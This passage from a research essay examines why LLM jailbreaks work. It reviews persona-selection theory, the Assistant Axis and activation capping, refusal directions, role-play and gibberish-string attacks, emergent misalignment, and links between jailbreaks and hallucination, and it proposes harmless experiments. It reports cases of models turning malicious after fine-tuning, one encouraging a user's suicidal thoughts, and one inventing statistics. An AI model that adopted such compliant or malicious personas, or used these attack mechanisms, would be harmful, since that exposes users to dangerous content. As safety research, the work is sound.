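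Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, add an account of post-training in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim the underlying idea is original. In their account, pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Each post-training example is then evidence that raises the weight of personas that would have given the approved answer and lowers the weight of the others. The result is a posterior over versions of "the Assistant", the character that answers users. The prompt updates this distribution further, and they explain many-shot jailbreaks as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with every request.

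The account therefore contains two updates. The first happens during training, which changes the weights, as in the reward formula of Korbak and colleagues. The second is inference from the prompt, and a jailbreak would have to exploit this second update.

Much of the evidence that Marks and colleagues cite concerns the first update. For example, models fine-tuned to write code with security holes later said in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. The proposed explanation is that someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious. This result is weaker support than it seems, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the same kind of explanation would also have fitted a model that stayed friendly. A follow-up is more convincing. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the same code no longer made the model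 broadly malicious, as one would expect if the code now indicated only that the speaker follows instructions.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The possibilities they describe range from a network that has no goals and only runs characters, like an operating system, to one that has alien goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. In between, a simple learned mechanism might select which character to run. They are unsure where current models fall in this range. The essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that persona theory is an incomplete model of how AI behaves.

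Some observations by Marks and colleagues suggest that the account does not fully explain refusal. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plain document, with no user and no assistant, that began as instructions for making a biological weapon. The model always changed the subject. If refusal were only a trait of an inferred Assistant, the model should have continued the document much as a base model would. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or that post-training may add something like a content filter, which would not involve inference about a speaker. They also note that a small share of a post-trained model's internal features, under 1% in one study, are absent from its base model, and that these often relate to refusal.

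### The Assistant Axis

If models infer a character, their activations should reflect which one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this in the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, asked it 240 questions in each role, and averaged its activations over the answers. In all three models, the roles differed most in how much they resembled the ordinary assistant, with reviewers and consultants resembling it most and bards and ghosts least. The paper defines the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles.

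The axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona directions form early in pre-training and still steer the post-trained model. Both results support the claim that post-training selects from characters the model already has.

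To test jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to adopt a persona likely to answer it. The models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering the activations towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful responses but increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases the model engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer, as we would expect if steering had changed its character.

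Distance from the Assistant only partly explains harmful responses, however. In another experiment, the models answered an innocent question in some role and then a harmful one. Their position on the axis after the first answer had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful responses, so it accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers. A posterior over many characters can accommodate this difference more easily than the two-mode formula can.

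Models also moved along the axis when nobody was trying to jailbreak them. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved them steadily away. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

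The latest user message predicted much of a model's position on the axis, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on that message than on the model's previous position. Like the effect of where a refusal appears in a many-shot prompt, this suggests that either the character can change from turn to turn or the model is doing something simpler than inference. But messages in the same conversation resemble each other, so some of the latest message's apparent effect may come from earlier ones.

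Fifteen turns may also be too few to show drift in coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long agentic coding sessions and found substantial drift in 17 of them. Drift varied widely even among Claude models, from 0.83 on the paper's scale for Haiku 4.5 to about zero for Opus 4.1. It mostly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, so it is weak evidence about refusals.

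Lu and colleagues then limited the drift with a method they call activation capping. If an activation h has a component along the axis v that is below a threshold τ, the method raises it to τ, and otherwise leaves it alone:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along v. If τ is 5 and the component is 3, the minimum is −2, so the method adds 2 along the axis. Lu and colleagues applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It reduced harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. If 65% to 88% of the prompts succeeded before, a 60% reduction would still leave 26% to 35%. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same kinds of test, so the reported reduction may be somewhat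 too high.

Capping leaves the prompt unchanged, so it shows that position on the axis itself affects whether persona jailbreaks work. To show that the position represents a probability, someone would still have to convert positions into log-odds of a character and predict how much each intervention changes the answers.

### Refusal has a narrower mechanism of its own

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and largely controls refusal. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

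Preliminary experiments by Arditi and colleagues suggest that removing the refusal direction leaves a model's personality unchanged. If so, refusal and character can each change without the other, since steering along the Assistant Axis made answers harmless mostly without making the model refuse. A defender of the character account could propose a speaker who is like the Assistant except that it never refuses. But then "character" would mean only whether the speaker refuses, and the account would be the same as the two-mode formula.

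Later work has corrected Arditi and colleagues' claim that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, so the different kinds of refusal still seem to share a common core.

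### Which part of a role-play prompt matters?

A role-play prompt usually does more than name a character. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) divided such prompts into a persona, a scenario and task instructions, and tested all eight combinations on four open models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. On average, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points.

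This counts less against an explanation based on character than it first appears to, because the persona was added last, when compliance was already high and had less room to rise. A scenario can also carry information about who is speaking. The scenario and the instructions each had a larger effect when the other was present, but independent pieces of evidence can also produce that pattern. If compliance starts at 1% and two clues each add 3 nats to the log-odds, the first raises it to 17% and the second to 80%. Comparing effects in percentage points therefore cannot show whether the parts combine as Bayes' rule requires, but fitting the eight combinations in log-odds could.

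Chowdhury and colleagues also compared the activations for harmful requests with those for harmless requests on the same topics. When role-play overcame a refusal, the difference between the two kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the words of the request, but only 9% to 14% at the tokens just before the answer. When the model still refused, the difference kept 26% to 30% of its strength at those later tokens. In most of the models, the role-play prompts lacked a standard opening instruction that the plain requests had, which could have contributed to these results. But Gemma, whose prompts did not differ in this way, showed the same pattern.

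So the model still represents the request as harmful, but this has less influence on the answer. That would fit either a speaker who knows the request is harmful and complies anyway, or a failure of the refusal mechanism with no change of speaker. Editing the activations just before the answer restored refusals, but the edits that reversed the scenario's effect also increased refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

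The link between character and jailbreaks is more direct in models that researchers have deliberately altered. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers of an "evil" character. Prompts that matched this character then worked much better as jailbreaks. They also trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 ordinary answers to prompts without it. These models showed the character mainly when the trigger was present. This makes sense as inference, because training had made the trigger strong evidence for the character, even if the word itself meant nothing. But the researchers trained this character into the models, and ordinary assistants may not have one that is so easy to activate.

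### Strings with no meaning

Automated searches can find strings that look like random characters but make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. These strings are the hardest case for the view that jailbreaks work through inference about the speaker, because no training text connects them with a compliant speaker. To raise the probability of a compliant speaker from 1% to 50%, a string would have to be 99 times as likely in text by compliant speakers as in other text. An ideal predictor would have no basis for such a ratio when the string almost never occurs.

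Marks and colleagues also doubt that the model treats the Assistant as more likely to comply with requests containing such a string. They suggest that the string exploits a "bug" in the network that makes the answer begin compliantly. The model then infers from this beginning that the Assistant is complying, and continues accordingly. They compare this to changing how a character behaves by getting the story's author drunk.

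The second step fits both the posterior reading and Qi and colleagues' results on answers that begin harmfully. The first step belongs to the Bayes gap, which can be wide for prompts this rare, and not to inference about character. The gap explains why a network could go wrong on strange strings, but not why these particular strings lead to compliance.

Arditi and colleagues studied one such string in a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They compared 128 harmful requests alone, with the string added, and with random strings of the same length added. The refusal direction was still strongly active at the end of the prompt after the random strings, but its activity fell to about the level for harmless requests after the effective string. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the effective string.

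This supports the idea of a bug, since a string that diverts attention from the request doesn't need to provide evidence about anyone. It also complicates the two-step explanation, because the refusal signal had already collapsed before the model wrote a word, so the same cause could produce both the compliant opening and the rest of the answer. Researchers could test which explanation is right by removing the string from the context once the answer has begun. The model should carry on if the opening words sustain compliance, but become more likely to stop if the string has to keep suppressing the refusal signal.

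More recent results suggest that these strings affect more than refusal. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used about two million synthetic stories to derive directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. They measured how meaningless strings changed the activations of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models just before the answer. Some of the largest shifts were towards concepts such as generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and gaming a preference model.

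Steering against these shifts lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.201 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along random directions lowered it only to 0.377 in Qwen and 0.332 in Llama. The shifts therefore affect how harmful the responses are, although the strings seem fragile in Qwen, where random steering also weakened them. Refusals of harmless requests did not increase.

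This may not show that a meaningless string changes the inferred speaker, because "generating harmful content" may describe what the model is about to write rather than who is writing it. Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that a strong reading on one direction can come from a related one. The reported concepts are also the ones that moved most out of more than a thousand. Even if the inferred speaker does change, that doesn't explain why a meaningless string should count as evidence for a different speaker.

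Calling the first step a bug is reasonable, but the account's defenders would need to say in advance which prompts can trigger one. They could limit bugs to prompts to which a base model assigns an extremely low probability. The account would then have to explain role-play in ordinary English as inference, and that explanation could turn out to be wrong.

### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

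The main rival explanation does not depend on the model inferring a speaker. In *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety training fails. First, developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set the first two goals against the third. Second, safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than pre-training does, so a model may be able to understand and answer a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not by itself solve either problem.

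Both explanations can work while the model remains the Assistant throughout. They therefore differ from the character account in what they predict inside the model and in how far further training should help:

| Explanation | Inside the model when a jailbreak works | Effect of more safety training on one kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred character | The representation of the speaker moves away from the Assistant before the answer begins | Helps against other prompts that suggest the same speaker, whatever their form |
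| Conflicting goals | The speaker stays the same, and instruction-following outweighs refusal | Helps wherever refusal was too weak, probably with more refusals of harmless requests |
| Gap in coverage | The speaker stays the same, and the refusal signal is weak | Helps mainly with that form and similar ones |

Evidence about the refusal direction doesn't favor any of the three explanations, because a change of speaker, a competing instruction and an unfamiliar form could each end by weakening the same signal. Telling them apart requires checking whether anything about the speaker changes before that signal weakens.

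For persona prompts, the work on the Assistant Axis supports the character account. Conflicting goals could explain why a model obeys an instruction to play a criminal, but they don't specifically predict that its compliance would depend on how far its activations are from those of a consultant. The results for whole role-play prompts give more support to conflicting goals, because the task instructions had the largest measured effect and the persona had the smallest.

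Neither a gap in coverage nor inference about character fully explains why the meaningless strings work as jailbreaks. Safety training presumably contained no such strings, so it could fail on them. But it didn't contain the random strings that Arditi and colleagues tested either, and those left the refusal signal intact. The diverted attention heads explain this difference better, at least in the one small model where anyone has traced it.

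The character account and the coverage account make opposite predictions about whether capping activations will stop jailbreaks that use requests in unusual forms. Lu and colleagues measured the effect of capping only on persona prompts. If the coverage account is right, the model's activations stay in the normal range for the Assistant when it answers such a request, so capping will leave them unchanged and the jailbreak will still work. If capping does stop the jailbreak, the unusual form must have moved the model away from the Assistant, as the character account predicts.

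## Do hallucination and jailbreaking have the same cause?

Researchers who say hallucination and jailbreaking have the same cause may mean that the same kind of inference produces both, that both depend on the same latent variable, or that changing how often one happens changes how often the other does.

No direct test could refute the first claim, because any model's outputs can be written as a mixture over sources. The formula describes correct answers and refusals equally well, so it doesn't explain what sets hallucination and jailbreaking apart.

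The other two claims can turn out to be false. Suppose a model infers whether the speaker is careful or careless. Careful speakers fabricate in 10% of their answers to hard questions and comply with 1% of harmful requests. For careless speakers, the rates are 60% and 81%. If a prompt raises compliance to 41%, the model must be assigning a probability of one half to a careless speaker, so fabrication under the same prompt should be 35%. If fabrication stays at 10%, the two failures don't depend on this one variable alone. The third claim is weaker, because an instruction to think before answering could reduce both failures even if they had nothing else in common.

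### Two losses with a similar form

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, try to show mathematically that the failures are related. They give each one a loss function and study how it responds to small changes in the vectors that represent the model's input. For jailbreaks, they use

jailbreak loss = −log p(y* | changed input)

where y* is a harmful text chosen in advance. Lowering this loss makes the text more likely. For hallucination, they use attention weights, which set how much the network draws on each position in the input when it produces an output token:

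hallucination loss = Σ [−log A_it + λ · Σ log A_ij], summed over output tokens i and, inside the brackets, over positions j other than t

Here A_it is the weight that output token i gives to a chosen position t, and λ sets the penalty for attending to other positions. The loss has no term for whether the output is true. Lowering the loss makes the model concentrate on one position, which would help if that position held the answer and hurt otherwise.

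Jin and colleagues argue that the two losses converge as the chosen text comes to dominate the output and the chosen position comes to dominate the attention. Each loss then reduces to minus the logarithm of a share that approaches 1. But the same happens to the loss for answering "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, so this convergence is not evidence of a common cause of failure. The proof is also circular, because it sets the difference between the losses to zero and solves for the attention weights that would make this true.

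The argument also works only if λ shrinks towards zero. With any fixed λ above zero, the hallucination loss falls without limit as attention to the other positions approaches zero, whereas the jailbreak loss cannot go below zero. But the paper's second argument, about gradients, works only if λ is much larger than 1, so the two arguments apply to different versions of the hallucination loss.

A loss's gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. Jin and colleagues show that the gradients of their two losses share a term for how a change in the input redistributes attention. Any loss that depends on the input through attention has a term like this, including the loss for "Paris".

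Jin and colleagues then measured the gradients on 50 commonsense questions in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two models that accept images as well as text, with the image input turned off. Both losses fell over 80 steps, as expected, since an optimiser was lowering them. More surprisingly, the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed above 0.93 for values of λ from 0.1 to 100. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity close to 0. The shared path through attention may be enough to explain the match. Comparing the jailbreak gradient with the gradient for a true, harmless answer would test this, but they report no such comparison.

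### Do defences against one failure help with the other?

The same paper tests the third claim more directly. Jin and colleagues took two methods for reducing hallucination and two jailbreak defences, and measured the effect of each on both failures. Without them, the models answered 13% to 20% of the visual questions correctly, and 75% to 86% of the jailbreak attempts succeeded. These are the average changes across models and tests, in percentage points:

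| Type of method | Correct answers | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to reduce hallucination | +22 | −47 |
| Designed to stop jailbreaks | +13 | −48 |

Changing one failure did change the other here, but there are ordinary explanations. One jailbreak defence instructs the model to write out its thoughts before responding, and the other instructs it to examine the image carefully, which could well help with a question about an optical illusion. The hallucination methods change how the models use images, and the jailbreak attempts also relied on images, so the methods may simply have disrupted the attempts. Jin and colleagues do not report whether the models also refused harmless requests more often. Misjudging the length of a line in a picture is also a very different error from inventing a birthday.

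The idea that reducing hallucination also helps against jailbreaks is still current, and the survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) repeats it. But Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found the opposite when they measured both failures in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They derived a direction in the model's activations by training a small add-on to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, then steered the model away from that direction:

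| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

Two existing methods for making models more truthful also weakened refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to attention heads that support both wrong answers and refusals. When they suppressed 20 of these heads, the model complied with harmful requests much more often.

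Strong steering in any direction can damage refusals, so these figures need a comparison with random directions of the same size. The paper's direction may also partly represent answering rather than declining. In the paper's example of a "truthful" response, a model that would otherwise have refused gives crime rates for six racial and ethnic groups. All six rates end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model probably made them up.

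Mahmoud and colleagues also showed that the trade-off can be avoided. They fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions while protecting the features involved in refusal. Its score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose slightly, from 34.8 to 36.5, and the success rate of harmful requests stayed below 1%. So reducing hallucination can make jailbreaks rarer, more common or about as common as before, depending on the method. An explanation based on a common cause would have to predict which of these effects a method will have.

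### Malice and invention inside the network

The second claim, about a shared latent variable, needs evidence from inside the network. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" and "hallucination". *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers write five pairs of instructions, each with one that induces the trait and one that suppresses it, and ask the model 20 questions under each instruction. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two conditions.

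Izawa and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, the same three attention heads contributed most to both "evil" and "hallucination". But they also contributed most to the other four traits in the study, which included humour and passion, so they probably affect style in general. In Qwen, steering towards hallucination worked best at a different layer from steering towards the other traits. Hallucination was also the only trait for which steering changed scores on a general-knowledge test by more than 0.5%.

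Since the hallucination vector comes from telling a model to make things up, it captures a willingness to invent rather than a lack of knowledge. That willingness could be related to malice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports that directions for honesty and harmlessness tend to point the same way across model families, though least clearly in Qwen. But malice also overlaps with other traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that the directions for "evil" and "impolite" develop in parallel.

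A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence of a link. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on false advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. The model then made malicious or illegal suggestions on unrelated subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder to show that this training had increased activity along a direction in the model's activations, which they call the "toxic persona". The same direction is strongly active on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona. Training on falsehoods therefore seems to move the model towards a character that some jailbreaks also evoke.

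Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar results in four open models trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Features related to jailbreak personas and deception became more active, while those related to refusal and the assistant's identity became less active.

However, Wang and colleagues separated the two failures by steering GPT-4o. Adding the toxic persona direction made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate. Another direction, related to sarcasm and satire, increased factual errors. If the model were imitating a single careless speaker, as in the example above, both failures should have risen together. Training on false advice can raise both because it strengthens several directions at once.

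A family of related characters fits these results better than a single latent variable does. The results also concern false or harmful advice of the kind the training rewarded, so they do not show what a model does when it lacks a fact.

### Fabrication inside jailbroken answers

Both failures can occur in one answer, when a model complies with a harmful request but produces something false or useless. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argue that many reported jailbreaks are of this kind. They use "hallucination" broadly, to include answers that go off topic, contradict the request or make no sense. An evaluator that checks only whether the model refused will count all of these as successful jailbreaks.

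To measure the problem, the researchers had human experts review 200 outputs, and the experts judged 90 harmful. The table compares the experts' verdicts with those of three automatic evaluators. AdvBench looks for refusal phrases, HarmBench uses a trained classifier, and BabyBLUE, the researchers' own system, adds checks on whether the answer is coherent, accurate and usable.

| Evaluator | Counted as jailbreaks | Harmful according to experts | Harmful outputs missed |
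|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 95 | 40 | 50 |
| HarmBench | 110 | 70 | 20 |
| BabyBLUE | 79 | 68 | 22 |

HarmBench therefore gave a success rate of 55%, while the experts' figure was 45%. AdvBench's total was closer only because the harmful outputs it missed nearly cancelled out its false alarms.

On a set of additional requests, the average success rate of attacks on the small model Vicuna-7B fell from 49% under HarmBench to about 24% under BabyBLUE. This drop is weaker evidence of inflation, because BabyBLUE only rechecks outputs that HarmBench's classifier has flagged, so its rate can't be higher.

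Inflated jailbreak success rates matter for the posterior reading because they confuse the model's willingness to answer with whether it gives the answer it would have given without safety training. If an evaluator counts any compliant answer as a success, a rising success rate shows only that the model has become more willing to answer.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, separated willingness from accuracy by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and measured how much accuracy the models lost:

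jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. One type of jailbreak reduced its accuracy by 91% in relative terms, to about 8%. Missing knowledge cannot explain this drop, because the model could solve the problems when nothing made it refuse.

Other jailbreaks barely reduce accuracy, and Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between the loss of accuracy and the jailbreak's success rate. This counts against the idea that a single variable controls both compliance and error, because any prompt that produced compliance should then also have produced errors. The loss also varies between models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest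 reasoning setting.

### Missing facts and shifted odds

Hallucination and jailbreaking most plausibly share a latent variable when a model repeats a misconception because a question's wording suggests an unreliable author. As in a role-play jailbreak, the prompt may change which speaker the model infers, and the model may be able to give a better answer under another prompt.

Unlike jailbreaks, invented facts can result from ordinary questions. A model asked for someone's birthday can give a wrong date even if its posterior is correct, because the training data never contained the right one.

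A jailbreak has to overcome safety training, which in the two-mode model means that the prompt must supply enough evidence to outweigh the low prior that training gave the harmful mode. Adding the birthday to the training data could stop the model from fabricating it, but would not change that prior. Teaching the model more facts could even make its jailbroken answers more accurate.

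## What experiment would separate this reading from its rivals?

A result supports the Bayesian reading over its rivals only if the reading predicted a number in advance and a rival predicted a different one. Few results so far meet that standard. The fitted curves use priors estimated from the same behaviour they describe, and almost any theory predicts that more examples of compliance lead to more compliance.

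None of the tests needs harmful content. Researchers could train a model to decline questions about gardening, then study which prompts make it answer them again. Nikolić and colleagues did something similar with mathematics.

### Measure the prior before the behaviour

If the prior comes from the training text, researchers can estimate it by counting examples wherever that text is public. For fabrication, they would count how often questions of a given form get an answer and how often they get an admission of ignorance. Suppose answers follow 95% of questions about birthdays and 60% of questions about the origin of a surname. A base model asked about people and surnames it has never seen should then answer at about those rates, without any parameters being fitted to its behaviour. If a familiarity switch controls whether the model answers, both rates should instead depend on how familiar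 the name looks. If benchmark grading is the main cause of guessing, the base model could match the counts while the assistant's rates shift towards whatever its training rewarded.

For refusals, researchers would train several models on texts that differ only in the share of writers who answer gardening questions. If each example in the prompt adds 0.3 to the log-odds, doubling the odds of an answering writer should move the crossover 2.3 examples earlier and leave the slope unchanged. A change in slope would mean the different mix of writers had also altered the likelihoods.

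In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this one. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. The first model had ordinary web text. The second had ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed, which was about 9% of the pre-training data. The third had ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents showing AI systems behaving badly, and the fourth had the same proportion showing them behaving well. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant in 4,174 high-stakes situations, about a third of which had no matching synthetic documents.

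| Text about AI | Bad action chosen, matching situations | Bad action chosen, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

So what a model reads about AI affects what it predicts an AI assistant will do, as the posterior reading requires. But the sizes of the effects don't fit a prior that simply counts texts. Adding documents about bad behaviour multiplied the odds of a bad action by 1.27, while adding documents about good behaviour divided them by 8.3. If the odds followed the ratio of bad to good portrayals, the added bad documents would amount to 22% of the good portrayals already in the data, and the added good documents to more than seven times those portrayals. Yet the two sets were about the same size. The good documents may have been more informative,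 since many describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it, but that would need a separate measurement.

Timing also mattered, and a count of texts does not capture it. Adding good documents only in the last 1% of base-model training gave a bad-action rate of 15.2% after post-training, while spreading about ten times as many throughout training gave 13.2%.

Some of the effect remained after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rate was 34% for the model trained on ordinary text and 9% for the one trained with extra good portrayals. But the model trained with extra bad portrayals, which had behaved worse than the ordinary one before post-training, now behaved better. Tice and colleagues did only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

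A smaller version could use an arbitrary trait. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although its training included no examples of this. Researchers could vary how many documents support or contradict such a statement, which would give a prior with known proportions.

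Even an exact count could not predict everything, as Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, show. They took 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, covering 25 sets of training data with three runs each, and gave each the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. They then sampled 20 responses from all 150 models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often each prompt failed to produce a refusal. These are the correlations after correcting for sampling noise:

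| What two models share | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same training data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two runs on the same data have the same ideal posterior, so if both matched it, their correlation would be 1. The shortfall comes from the Bayes gap or from differences in how safety training affected each base model. Models rerun with the same random seed on different hardware agreed with the original barely more than runs with different seeds did. The data mattered more for the overall failure rate, accounting for an estimated 49% of the variation between models, with a wide margin of error. A measured prior might therefore predict how often a model fails much better than it predicts which prompts cause the failures.

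### Check coherence on refusals themselves

The published martingale tests covered coin flips, numbers, medical records and multiple-choice questions. To test refusals the same way, researchers would let the gardening model write further turns for both the user and the assistant, then measure its probability of refusing. Suppose the probability starts at 60%. If it rises to 70% after a generated refusal and falls to 45% after a generated answer, the average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 60%, and the model is coherent. If it instead rises to 80% and falls to 50%, the average is 68%, so the model has become more likely to refuse without any new evidence. A tendency to copy earlier refusals could easily cause this drift.

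Testing whether counter-evidence cancels evidence requires the right scale. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures evidence by how far it moves the log-odds from the model's starting belief:

weight of evidence = ± [log-odds after k pieces − log-odds before any] × 10 / ln 10

The sign is positive if the hypothesis is true and negative if it is false. The last factor converts nats into decibans (one deciban is about 0.23 nats). For an ideal Bayesian, the result depends only on the evidence, not on the starting belief.

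Researchers could test this with the gardening model's examples. Under the two-mode formula, an example of answering and an example of declining may shift the log-odds of answering by different amounts, but each amount should be the same at any starting probability. Under the gradient-step account of many-shot prompts, the amounts depend on the current probability. With a step size of 0.3 and a 2% chance of answering, an example of answering raises the log-odds by 0.294 and an example of declining lowers them by only 0.006. At 50%, each shifts them by 0.15. They could measure both shifts at one starting probability and see which account predicts the shifts at another.

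Existing studies of counter-evidence cover other subjects, and most use scales other than log-odds. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models estimated a patient's risk as new information arrived. Strong evidence that the patient was getting worse moved the estimates 19.65 percentage points more than matched evidence of improvement did. For subtle evidence, the difference was 4.78 points. But percentage points are misleading here, as they were for the parts of role-play prompts. From a risk of 20%, one nat of bad news raises a Bayesian's estimate by 20 points, while one nat of good news lowers it by 12. The asymmetry for moderate and strong evidence remained after adjusting for how far each estimate could still move, but this adjustment isn't equivalent to comparing log-odds. The matched pieces of evidence might also differ in how informative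 they are.

*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions, reports confirmation bias in nearly all the models tested. Several often identified an update as weakening a conclusion but still answered that the conclusion followed. Keeping a weakened conclusion is consistent with Bayes' rule, so yes-or-no answers are not enough to show a violation.

Another test uses different evidence to bring a model to the same probability. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a harmless design that would suit this test, in which the model receives a record of coin flips and then 8, 16 or 32 new flips in several orders. A Bayesian with a uniform prior gives heads a 75% chance on the next flip after either five heads in six flips or 23 heads in 30. If 16 new flips then include only four heads, that chance falls to 42% in the first case but only to 58% in the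 second.

For refusals, researchers could use steering to bring the gardening model to the same probability of answering after 10 examples and after 100, then add one more example to each prompt. The two-mode formula and the gradient-step account both predict equal changes in log-odds. The discounted formula of Bigelow and colleagues, with evidence growing as the square root of the number of examples, predicts a change about three times as large after 10 examples as after 100.

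Researchers should also repeat each test with the examples in random orders, and tell the model that the order is random. As Chlon and colleagues point out, averaging over orders makes sense only when the order carries no information about the task. If the model isn't told that the order is random, a defender of this reading could attribute any order effect to an assistant that changes its behaviour over time.

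### Predict one kind of prompt from another

If priors and evidence are real quantities, estimates of them from one kind of prompt should predict the model's behavior on another. Suppose the gardening model answers 2% of the time with no examples, and each example adds 0.3 to the log-odds, so the crossover comes at 13 examples. Suppose also that describing the assistant as a keen gardener, with no examples, raises the rate to 10%. The description then adds 1.69 to the log-odds, as much as 5.6 examples, so the Bayesian formula predicts a crossover at about 7 examples when the description comes first.

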